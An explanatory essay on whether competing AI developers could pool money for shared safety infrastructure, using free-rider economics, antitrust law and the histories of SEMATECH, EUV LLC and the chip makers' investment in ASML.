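# Could rival AI developers jointly fund shared safety infrastructure?

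## Why rivals sometimes pool money, and why they often do not

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also share problems, such as finding out whether a new model is dangerous before they release it. Shared safety infrastructure means tools, facilities or staff for making AI safer that several developers pay for and use. Firms in other industries have kept competing while funding common projects through pooled investment, which is money, staff or equipment that several firms commit to one project under agreed rules.

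An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially whether it is dangerous. A shared evaluation suite might hold a few hundred tasks that measure how far a model can get in breaking into a computer network, scored the same way at every company. Interpretability tools are methods and software for working out what happens inside a model, such as a program that records a model's internal activity while it answers questions and flags the patterns that tend to accompany false answers. Secure compute means computing facilities protected well enough to hold or test valuable or dangerous models. One example is a guarded data centre with no internet connection, where outside testers can examine an unreleased model but cannot copy it.

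Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that joint evaluations can catch blind spots specific to one company. Pooled computing power would also help smaller developers and give companies less excuse to drop safety work when hardware is scarce.

The proposal goes back at least to 2019, when *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by holding back. Careful testing takes time and money. If being first to market is profitable, a company that skimps on testing moves ahead, but if all of them skimp, they finish in roughly the same order with riskier products. According to the paper, a company will cooperate when it trusts the others to do so and when everyone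 gains a lot from cooperation. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating, and if all lose heavily when nobody cooperates.

One of their four recommendations was to pool resources on research problems, within antitrust law. They suggested joint work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), common benchmarks and datasets for safety research. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) came closer to proposing shared infrastructure in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to share tools for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and called for support for interpretability research and for joint work by industry and universities on secure hardware. They also recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits by outsiders.

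### The free-rider problem

Shared infrastructure is hard to fund when firms can benefit from it without paying, which is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines the problem as one in which each member's incentive not to contribute endangers the efficient production of the good. Suppose an evaluation suite costs 40 to build, is worth 15 to each of four developers, A, B, C and D, and can be used by anyone once it exists. The total benefit is 60, so the suite is worth building, but no developer will fund it alone because it would spend 40 to get 15.

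| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | none left |
| 3 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| 1 | 40 | −25 | 15 |

If all four share the cost, each gains 5. But D can see that A, B and C would still gain slightly if they paid for everything themselves, in which case D would gain 15 by staying out. This works only if the other three all pay. If C also drops out, A and B would lose 5 each, so they will not go ahead.

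Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed a game of this kind, in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the good is provided only if enough players contribute. They found that having exactly enough contributors is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the example, that equilibrium has three developers paying and one free-riding. All four would prefer to be the free rider, and the example does not determine which one is. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, since a single contribution of 13.3 buys nothing.

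If the four developers cannot talk, each must decide separately whether to pledge 13.3, which is refunded if fewer than three pledge. If all four follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium with any chance of success has each pledging with probability 3/11. The suite is then funded about 6 percent of the time, and each developer gains 0.3 on average, compared with 5 under an even split. The developers therefore have good reason to talk and agree on who pays.

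Small numbers help with that. The philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will fail if he backs out, while a thousand people could never manage it. Four developers are much closer to the two neighbours. They could sign a contract under which the work starts only if all four pay, so that D must choose between a gain of 5 and nothing. But D may not believe the condition will hold, because once it has refused, the other three would still gain 1.7 each by dropping the condition and carrying on. However, people dislike being the "sucker" whose contribution others exploit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and executives at A, B and C might turn down a gain of 1.7 for that reason alone.

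Excluding non-payers changes the result more reliably. If only members can use the suite, D gets nothing by staying out and 5 by joining, so D joins. Economists call this kind of resource a club good, meaning that one member's use takes nothing from another's, but the owners can keep non-payers out, as a theatre does. Exclusion is possible with a computing facility but not with a method published in a paper. It also has a drawback specific to safety, because the excluded developer keeps releasing models to the same public with poorer tests.

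Two other remedies do not require excluding developers that don't pay. The economist Mancur Olson suggested attaching private benefits to membership, as trade unions do with discounted insurance. A safety consortium might offer members a vote on which tests to build first. The other remedy is compulsion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research, because the costs come up front and the benefits spill over to others. If a government required developers to carry insurance, and a mutual they owned provided it, each would in effect be paying into a joint venture on safety research.

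### When the tool also helps a rival

Developers care about one another's success, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose the suite improves every developer's product, and each developer loses 3 for every rival the suite helps. With three rivals the loss is 9, so the suite's value to each developer falls from 15 to 6. The total value to all four is then 24, which is less than the cost of 40, so nobody builds it.

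Excluding some developers no longer makes the project worth funding. A club of two would value the suite at 12 each, or 24 together, and a club of three at 9 each, or 27 together. Neither total covers the cost. Even mild rivalry can prevent a pool of all four from breaking even, since the loss per rival must stay below about 1.7, one ninth of the suite's original value to each developer.

Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, worked out the general case. A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects other firms' profits, while firms deciding together take this into account. Joint decisions therefore lead to more research if one firm's research raises the others' profits, and less if it lowers them. The incentive to cut back is strongest among firms selling close substitutes. But when rivals would pick up the results anyway, a pool makes them pay beforehand,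 so spending can rise. Even a pool of the whole industry leaves out what customers gain. In the example, the 24 excludes the public's benefit from safer models. If that benefit exceeded 16, the suite would be worth building, but the developers would still not build it.

This is why pools tend to form around precompetitive work, meaning work whose results all rivals need and none expects to use to win customers. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* repeats a shorter definition from the software industry, "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". The best statistical evidence for the pattern comes from Japan. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) studied government-sponsored consortia formed there between 1980 and 1992, with usable data on about 145. It counted the patents that member firms took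 out in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint work.

Japanese research consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and when the firms' own research managers rated the research as more basic. They did worse when members competed directly, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the result lost statistical significance in the most demanding test. Taking part raised patenting by only about 5 percent in the comparison that best controlled for differences between firms, and patents are a poor measure of safety. The Japanese government also subsidised these consortia and often chose members that did not compete directly, so AI developers organising a pool by themselves might do worse.

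Some AI safety work may be precompetitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, holds that some safety advances give developers little competitive edge while benefiting everyone, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. That seems right for a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since few customers choose a model on that basis. It is less obviously right for interpretability, because a tool that explains why a model makes mistakes may also help its owner build a better model, and then something like the loss of 3 applies. Askell and colleagues had already warned that research results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

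Developers also benefit when their rivals are safer, because a serious accident at one could reduce sales, or worse, at all of them. If that benefit is 2 for every rival helped, the net loss per rival drops from 3 to 1, the suite is worth 12 to each developer and 48 in all, and the pool is viable again. Free riding also gets harder, because three payers at 13.3 each would now lose money, so D can no longer count on them to go ahead.

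*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the same tension between two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. When the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is to race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible equilibria. At high levels, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing forever is not.

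The model covers how fast firms develop AI but not how they might share costs, and it assumes that the safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. A faster rate widens the range of conditions under which restraint can hold. If shared infrastructure sped up safety research, it might therefore make caution easier to sustain as well as improve the tests. It would not guarantee caution, because racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed.

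### Four ways to pool

The simplest arrangement is a grant fund. Developers pay into it, and a small staff or an outside board gives the money to researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has one called the AI Safety Fund. A fund is easy to start, but developers can easily stop paying into it. If the researchers publish their results, developers who didn't pay get them too, so the free-rider problem applies in full.

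A consortium is a group of firms, sometimes joined by a government, that fund and govern joint work while still competing with each other. In a membership consortium with its own staff, the firms pay dues and may add in-kind contributions of staff time, data or equipment. SEMATECH, through which American chip makers shared the cost of manufacturing research, was of this type. Members can keep results to themselves, at least for a while, which gives outsiders a reason to join. The firms have to agree on what to work on and then transfer the results to their own companies, and the ultraviolet paper lists both among the standard difficulties.

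Developers could instead invest together in an independent supplier that sells the tool to the whole industry. Katz and Ordover mention a version in which market leaders put venture capital into a stand-alone startup. This addresses free riding by charging every developer that buys the tool, whether or not it invested. In the original example, before any losses to rivals, a supplier that spends 40 on the suite and charges each developer 11 takes in 44, so the investors get their money back with a small profit. But the supplier needs customers, and a supplier of safety tests has none if developers can release models without using the tests.

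Under the tightest arrangement, the developers set up a company that they jointly own and that does defined work for their benefit. The owners control who gets access, and they can put in sums too large for annual dues. They are also in close and regular contact. Katz and Ordover pointed out that a joint venture can become an occasion for rivals to discuss how to avoid competing, or to swap information about costs and demand.

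Antitrust law, which polices agreements between rivals, exists partly to stop that. Under the per se rule, US courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives price fixing, bid rigging and market division as examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. According to the FTC, part of that test is whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits. Splitting the cost of an evaluation suite would ordinarily fall under the rule of reason. A promise by the same developers to hold back any model that fails the suite is riskier. It could count as an output restriction, which is an agreement to make, improve or release less than they otherwise would, and Felstead notes that courts ordinarily condemn those per se. Firms planning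 a joint project also have less official guidance than they once did, because the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the agencies began asking for views on possible new ones only in February 2026.

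## SEMATECH: American chip makers share the cost of manufacturing research

American chip makers set up SEMATECH (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology), a membership consortium, in 1987, mostly because they feared Japanese competition. Japanese factories had overtaken American ones in yield, the share of chips on a wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes hundreds of chips at once) that pass their electrical test. A higher yield makes each working chip cheaper to produce. In 1981 the average yield was 55 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Japan. By 1986 it was 60 percent in the United States and 75 percent in Japan. These figures come from the research firm VLSI Research and are cited in *Federal Research* (July 1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. In the National Research Council's *Securing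 the Future* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that American firms used to argue with customers over whether a quality standard of 1 percent was good enough or should be 0.4 percent.

The Defense Department worried too, because weapons depended on chips. A task force of its Defense Science Board compared Japan and the United States in 25 chip products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the two were about level in the rest, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1989).

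Fourteen companies with about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity joined, including AT&T, IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. A 1984 research act had already reduced the antitrust risk of such a venture. Foreign-owned firms could not join. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, while Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report the same of NEC.

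The companies incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987, four months before Congress authorised any money for it. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, opponents of federal support did not want the government promoting particular companies or even a whole industry. The Defense Department and many leading chip makers answered that American firms were competing with Japanese conglomerates and government-financed research. They won, and the department committed to provide $500 million over five years.

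### What members paid

Each member owed 1 percent of its annual chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A member that made electronic equipment could base its payment on the value of the chips it bought instead. Because of these limits, the smallest companies paid much more than 1 percent and the largest paid much less.

| Annual chip sales | 1 percent of sales | Dues owed | Dues as a share of sales |
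|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2 percent |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1 percent |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5 percent |

The smallest of these companies pays four times as large a share of its sales to SEMATECH as the largest does. Before SEMATECH, members spent about 10 percent of sales on research. If both companies spent that much, the smallest would contribute a fifth of its research budget and the largest a twentieth.

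SEMATECH defended the formula by saying it stopped big members from dominating. Every member had one vote on the board and equal access to the results, no matter how much it paid. But Irwin and Klenow wrote that larger firms "reputedly have more say" over the spending.

The Defense Department matched the dues through its research agency, DARPA, but by law the government could pay no more than half the cost. The budget was about $200 million a year, so the middle company in the table got access to a programme 40 times the size of its dues. Taxpayers also covered some of the private half, because five of the 13 members that answered GAO had charged part of their dues, or part of the pay of staff they lent to SEMATECH, to government contracts as overhead. The largest sum any of them could name was $2.4 million over several years.

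Members committed to full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since the founding, so it saved nothing by waiting to see whether SEMATECH worked. The back-dues rule was meant to discourage free riding, but it also made joining more expensive every year. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule but had not yet changed the contract because no serious applicant had come forward.

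### From joint processes to better machines

Members lent SEMATECH engineers, usually for two years. In 1991, 219 of its 716 staff were on loan, making up nearly 60 percent of its technical workforce. SEMATECH reimbursed members for their salaries. It also promised not to hire a borrowed engineer permanently without the member's consent, since companies would otherwise not have lent their best people. The engineers took what they learned back to their companies, and executives told GAO that this worked better than other ways of passing on results.

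SEMATECH put its headquarters in Austin after Texas offered a site and buildings. It built a fabrication plant there in 32 weeks, when two years was typical. Building the plant and renovating SEMATECH's offices cost $177 million. In November 1988 it gave every member the plant's plans and specifications and held a three-day workshop for more than 200 people. GAO reported that six members planned to copy the design.

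The members meant to use this plant to develop advanced manufacturing processes together. Making a chip took more than 100 steps, and the details of those steps were among a chip maker's most valuable secrets. To save time, SEMATECH started with processes that members already had. AT&T lent one for a memory chip but considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the process data with the other members. SEMATECH showed that it could make the chip, then stopped trying to raise the yield because the other members would not have benefited. Its chief operating officer also acknowledged that making wafers from beginning to end duplicated what members did themselves.

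An internal SEMATECH study in early 1989 found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American companies. SEMATECH concluded that its members' American suppliers would not survive without a major effort, and it shifted spending toward outside research. It had originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. By 1991 it was spending about 48 percent on outside research, mostly through contracts with equipment and materials companies, and using only about 60 percent of its plant's capacity. These figures are from GAO's September 1992 report *Federal Research*, on the lessons of SEMATECH's first five years.

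Rivals found it easier to improve suppliers' machines than to develop processes together. A better etching machine is useful to every chip maker, and each can fit it into its own process without revealing that process. Several members had asked one supplier, Silicon Valley Group, for custom changes to the same machine, and the company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, the top ten became the standard version, and development took nine months less. At least eight members adopted a common method for calculating what a machine costs over its lifetime. Once their engineers were talking, members often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

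All of this was applied research. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money supported projects meant to give usable results within one to three years. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that Japanese consortia did better with more basic work, but SEMATECH's members cooperated on research quite close to commercial use. It seems to have mattered more that they were improving something they all bought rather than something they sold in competition with one another.

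SEMATECH's members still had to decide who could buy the improved machines. At first, a supplier that took SEMATECH's money could sell the resulting machine only to members for a year. Non-members objected, and so did suppliers, which needed customers everywhere. Chip makers in Japan alone bought 42 percent of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991. SEMATECH dropped the rule that year, but members could still order and receive new machines first, a lead that Irwin and Klenow put at six to nine months. The members had set out to fund a club good, but their Japanese competitors could now buy the machines too, which made it close to a public good. The president of VLSI Research warned that SEMATECH would face a free-rider problem unless it gave its members some specific advantage.

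### Members that left and a supplier that failed

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic had already told GAO that their returns were lower than they expected when they joined. Both had wanted help improving yields and cutting costs, which was the original programme. The shift towards supporting equipment companies made cooperation easier, but it also removed the departing members' reason for belonging.

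GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside SEMATECH, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the $1 million minimum. Executives at some small companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. The ten companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, though half of the executives thought SEMATECH was at least moderately improving the American industry's competitive position. Four said that information, such as seminars and technical papers, would help them most. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to part of the programme.

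SEMATECH's largest research effort went into lithography, in which a machine called a stepper projects circuit patterns onto a wafer. Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of the world market for steppers by 1991. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two American suppliers, GCA and a division of Silicon Valley Group. It bought 14 of GCA's steppers and placed them with four member companies for testing on production lines. In July 1992 GAO reported that the two suppliers' new machines were closing the technology gap, and that Digital Equipment would install GCA's in a new plant.

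Joint funding paid for better steppers, but it did not bring GCA the orders it needed. Four members tested the machines with an option, but no obligation, to buy them. IBM bought its machines, while Advanced Micro Devices returned two and leased the other two. GCA's parent company tried to sell it in early 1993, failed, and closed the stepper factory.

Changing course left SEMATECH with surplus equipment, including GCA's 14 steppers. The surplus had cost $55.2 million and had a book value of $19.2 million at the end of 1991. GAO thought that with a careful study of the suppliers at the start, SEMATECH would have moved money to them sooner and might have built a cheaper plant.

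### Whether SEMATECH added to research or replaced it

Irwin and Klenow asked how membership affected a company's own research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to others, so their total spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so total spending falls.

They made the second idea precise with a simple model:

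effective research = own research + θ × SEMATECH's spending

Here θ (theta) is the number of dollars of a member's own research that one dollar spent at SEMATECH can replace. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the total. SEMATECH then spends an amount equal to 28 percent of one member's sales. A member can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales and know just as much as before, so its total spending, including dues, falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales. If θ is 0.1, the member cuts 2.8 percent of sales from its own research, pays 1 percent in dues and saves 1.8 percent. Under pure commitment, total spending would instead rise by up to 1 percent of sales.

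Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, or 689 yearly observations, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared members with other firms before and after SEMATECH began, adjusting for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide swings, company age and the previous year's research spending. Members' research spending fell by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales relative to other firms. At 1.4 percent, the drop came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Members' spending had actually risen from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but non-members' had risen more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

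Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mostly replaced duplicate research, and that this did not justify a subsidy because companies already gain by sharing costs. Their model can also be used to estimate roughly how much the subsidy mattered. A fall of 1.4 percent implies a θ of about 0.086, so each dollar of dues replaced about $2.40 of a member's own research. Without the federal match, it would have replaced $1.20, still a small gain. With only seven members and no match, it would have replaced 60 cents, so companies would have lost money by joining.

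These numbers deserve little weight, because Flamm and Wang found serious problems when they rechecked the data. Twelve of the 71 firms did not produce semiconductors, and ten others designed chips without making them. The published table swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been about 0.01. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the margins of error stayed very wide. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, "to the extent that these exercises can be believed".

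They also disputed the argument about subsidies. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting work on their own products. If that work is too expensive for either to do alone, splitting the cost may let both go ahead, which would increase the total amount of research. A fall in spending would not settle whether subsidies are justified either, because a company that invents something useful may capture only part of its value to society even when no rival copies it.

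Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated members' returns on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. According to Flamm and Wang, members had never consistently tracked the value of what they received, so the figures rested partly on guesses. Where a company would not guess, the researchers counted the benefit as zero, and they thought they had probably understated the return. They did not try to estimate the benefit to anyone outside SEMATECH. John Horrigan used share prices instead in his 1996 doctoral thesis. He found that SEMATECH's technical announcements clearly raised the value of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but did little for specialists such as Intel. Some non-members also gained, which fits the worry about free riders.

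When GAO asked members about their returns, six said in 1992 that they were at least breaking even, and two more said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, three companies gave no overall answer, and Micron, which was already leaving, did not reply. NCR said SEMATECH had helped it bring new technology into its factories 9 to 12 months sooner. GAO also judged SEMATECH on schedule to show, by the end of 1992, that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. However, SEMATECH had set out to regain world leadership by then, and several members thought this achievement would only bring the United States level with Japan in equipment.

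American chip makers' share of the world market rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, and people in the industry widely credited SEMATECH with part of this recovery. But the dollar had fallen sharply at about the time SEMATECH began, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement had also weakened Japanese competition, and the market was shifting from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery.

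The timing also weakens the case that SEMATECH caused the industry's recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, but SEMATECH dedicated its plant only that November and finished its first complete chips in March 1989. The gap between Japanese and American yields narrowed from 19 points in 1987 to 9 in 1991, and half of that narrowing had happened by 1988. SEMATECH may well have helped after that, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without it.

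### After the federal money ended

In 1992 GAO asked members whether they would pay more if the government cut its annual contribution from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members indicated they would not. Texas Instruments said any extra money would have to come from work such as developing new products. But when federal funding ended in 1996, the members kept SEMATECH going, and Flamm and Wang report that they paid more than they had before. This is better evidence that the companies still in SEMATECH found it worth the money than any of the surveys or regressions. It doesn't show whether the companies that had left found it worthwhile, or whether SEMATECH would have started without a subsidy.

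SEMATECH also opened up to foreign companies. It began working with them in 1995 on technology for larger wafers, and by 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members. Dues for the international projects were secret. Semiconductor Digest estimated them from a combined budget of about $80 million and 15 members, which works out to a little over $5 million each. Samsung and LG had stayed out because of their own financial difficulties.

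In 2007 SEMATECH moved its headquarters to Albany, where New York State had provided funding. It declined for years, and in 2015 SUNY Polytechnic, a state university, absorbed it.

Congress returned to the idea in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center. Officials arranged for a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. SEMATECH had charged latecomers for the years they missed, but Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) offered a discount of 66 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in 2026. A large research university would pay $16,500 in the first year and $50,000 by the third. Fees for chip companies depended on their revenue.

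Natcast did not last long enough to test the scheme. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to make Natcast the centre's operator for ten years, with a grant of up to $7.4 billion. That August Lutnick (2025), the new Commerce Secretary, wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the government had violated federal law by setting up the company. According to Verdict's *US Commerce Department revokes $7.4bn Biden-era grant*, the objection was that agencies may not form corporations without explicit legal authority. The department declared the agreement invalid and handed the centre to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of its own agencies.

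SEMATECH had been less exposed to this kind of reversal because its members had incorporated it themselves and paid at least half of its costs, whereas nearly all of Natcast's money was to come from one grant. The decision also put at risk a research facility in Tempe, Arizona, that was due to open in 2028, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Facility Threatened as Commerce Department Pulls $7.4B in CHIPS Funding*. The American Institute of Physics reported that the administration then planned to distribute billions of dollars through a single call for proposals.

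## Chip makers invest in their common supplier of lithography machines

SEMATECH helped pay for better American lithography machines, but one of its two main suppliers closed anyway. Later, in 1997, a group of chip makers led by Intel began pooling money to pay US government laboratories to develop a new kind of lithography machine. In 2012 Intel and two of its rivals bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company that was trying to sell that kind of machine, and paid for part of its research.

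A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer. A light-sensitive chemical on the wafer records the pattern, which the factory then etches into the surface. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up a chip in layers. Light spreads out as it passes through small openings, and longer wavelengths spread more, so fine patterns need short wavelengths. Potter (2025) reports in *Chips* that early machines used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

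EUV light is hard to make and steer. The machine produces it by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly flawless mirrors instead of passing through lenses. But EUV cuts the number of lithography steps needed to make a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation from 34 with the older deep-ultraviolet method to nine, according to an ASML estimate cited in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

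For a long time it was unclear whether anyone would need EUV. When engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed a version in 1986, government reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features that small. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked it last of four candidate technologies. According to Potter, IBM alone may have spent more than a billion dollars on another candidate, X-ray lithography, which never reached mass production. Meanwhile, engineers kept improving the older machines. A supplier that paid for development by itself risked backing the wrong technology or waiting decades for customers.

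### EUV LLC pays the national laboratories

The US Department of Energy paid for early EUV research at its national laboratories, then ended the programme in the mid-1990s as its budget shrank. Intel provided money to keep the researchers together. In March 1997 Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Motorola signed a research agreement with three of the laboratories through a new company, EUV LLC.

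EUV LLC would spend $250 million over three years, which Intel described as the largest investment private industry had ever made in an Energy Department research project. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), this covered all of the laboratories' costs, and other American companies could join for at least $5 million. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, had paid only about half of its costs. But EUV LLC built on research that taxpayers had already funded, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005.

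In return, EUV LLC got access to more than 100 researchers and the rights to all the intellectual property the programme produced. The Energy Department kept a free licence for defence uses. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) notes that the department's standard agreement also lets it force a partner to license an invention to others in exceptional cases, such as a threat to health or safety.

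The founding members made chips, not lithography machines, so they had to license the technology to a company that did. In 1997 Nikon had 50 percent of the world market for steppers, Canon 29 percent, ASML 10 percent, and all the American suppliers together less than 10 percent. EUV LLC was negotiating with several suppliers, including Nikon. Critics objected that a foreign competitor would get technology from American public laboratories and might use it to drive the American suppliers out of business. They considered SEMATECH a better model because it had linked American chip makers with American suppliers. Supporters replied that EUV LLC was paying for the work and so had the right to choose the best manufacturer, and that the agreement already required manufacturing in the United States.

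The US government prevented EUV LLC from licensing Japanese suppliers but allowed ASML to join. Intel had pushed for ASML's admission because it thought the company would speed up the research, while some officials objected to sending publicly funded technology to a Dutch company. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported the signing in June 1999. According to VerWey, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one and to buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. It also agreed to share what it learned from a European research programme it led.

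SEMATECH had tried to keep American suppliers in business, while the members of EUV LLC mainly wanted somebody to make the EUV machine. In 2001 ASML bought the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group, one of the two suppliers SEMATECH had supported. VerWey writes that this left the United States without a lithography supplier.

EUV LLC produced a working prototype. By then it had six chip makers as members, and Anderson's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled* reported that factories were expected to use the technology by 2005. The consortium closed in 2004 after solving many of the problems it had listed in 1997, but the light source was still too weak and short-lived, and nobody could reliably make masks without defects. One speaker told a conference in 2005, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." With their pooled money, the chip makers had shown that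 the machine could work, but turning it into a product would cost far more than $250 million.

### Three rivals buy into ASML

Intel supported possible suppliers both before and after EUV LLC closed its books. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV, and it invested $20 million in Cymer, a Californian company that was developing the light source. Intel still failed to keep several suppliers working on EUV. Canon gave up by 2009, and Nikon did so in 2011 because of the cost. ASML and Nikon had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but the first preproduction machine ASML shipped, in 2010, cost $120 million.

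ASML (2012) then invited its largest customers to buy up to 25 percent of its shares and fund research for five years. The money was meant to speed up the development of EUV and of machines for 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the standard 300 mm wafer. Intel (2012) said that earlier moves to larger wafers had cut the cost of each chip by 30 to 40 percent, and hoped the programme would bring both technologies into use up to two years sooner.

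Intel joined in July. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by other companies, joined in early August. Samsung joined three weeks later, completing ASML's programme.

| Investor | Paid for shares | Stake in ASML | Committed to research, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €2.5 billion | 15 percent | €829 million |
| TSMC | €838 million | 5 percent | €276 million |
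| Samsung | €503 million | 3 percent | €276 million |
| Total | €3.85 billion | 23 percent | €1.38 billion |

Only the money in the last column paid for research. ASML passed the whole €3.85 billion to its other shareholders, who received €918 for every 100 shares they held and kept 77 of those shares. That was almost three times what ASML was raising for research, and it had also been buying back its own shares until the programme made it suspend the purchases. This is hard to reconcile with VerWey's claim that ASML was short of cash. It seems more likely that ASML could have found the money but did not want to take so much of the risk alone.

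The shares made it easier for the customers to share that risk, because they would own part of any profit that their research money helped to create. Intel paid €39.91 for each of its nearly 63 million shares and committed about €13 per share to research. To recover that commitment from its shares alone, it needed the price to rise by one third, to about €53. TSMC needed the same percentage rise, while Samsung, which made the same research commitment as TSMC but bought fewer shares, needed about 55 percent. These figures exclude interest, dividends and anything the companies gained by using the machines.

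### Terms that kept the supplier independent

Chip makers had reason to worry about a rival owning 15 percent of the company that sold them their most important machines. ASML therefore put the investors' shares in Dutch foundations, and the investors could vote only in exceptional circumstances. According to an ASML filing with US regulators, Intel could vote on matters such as issuing or buying back a quarter or more of ASML's shares, selling substantially all of the business, and dissolving the company. For six years, Intel generally could not own more than 19.9 percent of ASML.

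Each investor signed its own contracts with ASML. Under ASML and Intel's *450mm NRE Funding Agreement* (2012), ASML alone controlled the project and owned everything it invented. Each year, Intel received a general spending report and could send in an independent auditor once. It could not share ASML's reports without permission. This arrangement gave rivals fewer chances to learn one another's secrets than SEMATECH did, where engineers from competing companies worked together for years.

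The contract also stated that Intel wanted the machines to be available to "the whole industry, without limitation or encumbrances". ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said much the same when he announced the programme, and ASML repeated it when TSMC joined. ASML's customers did not ask for a period of exclusive sales like SEMATECH's. Any chip maker could buy an EUV machine whether or not it had paid for the research.

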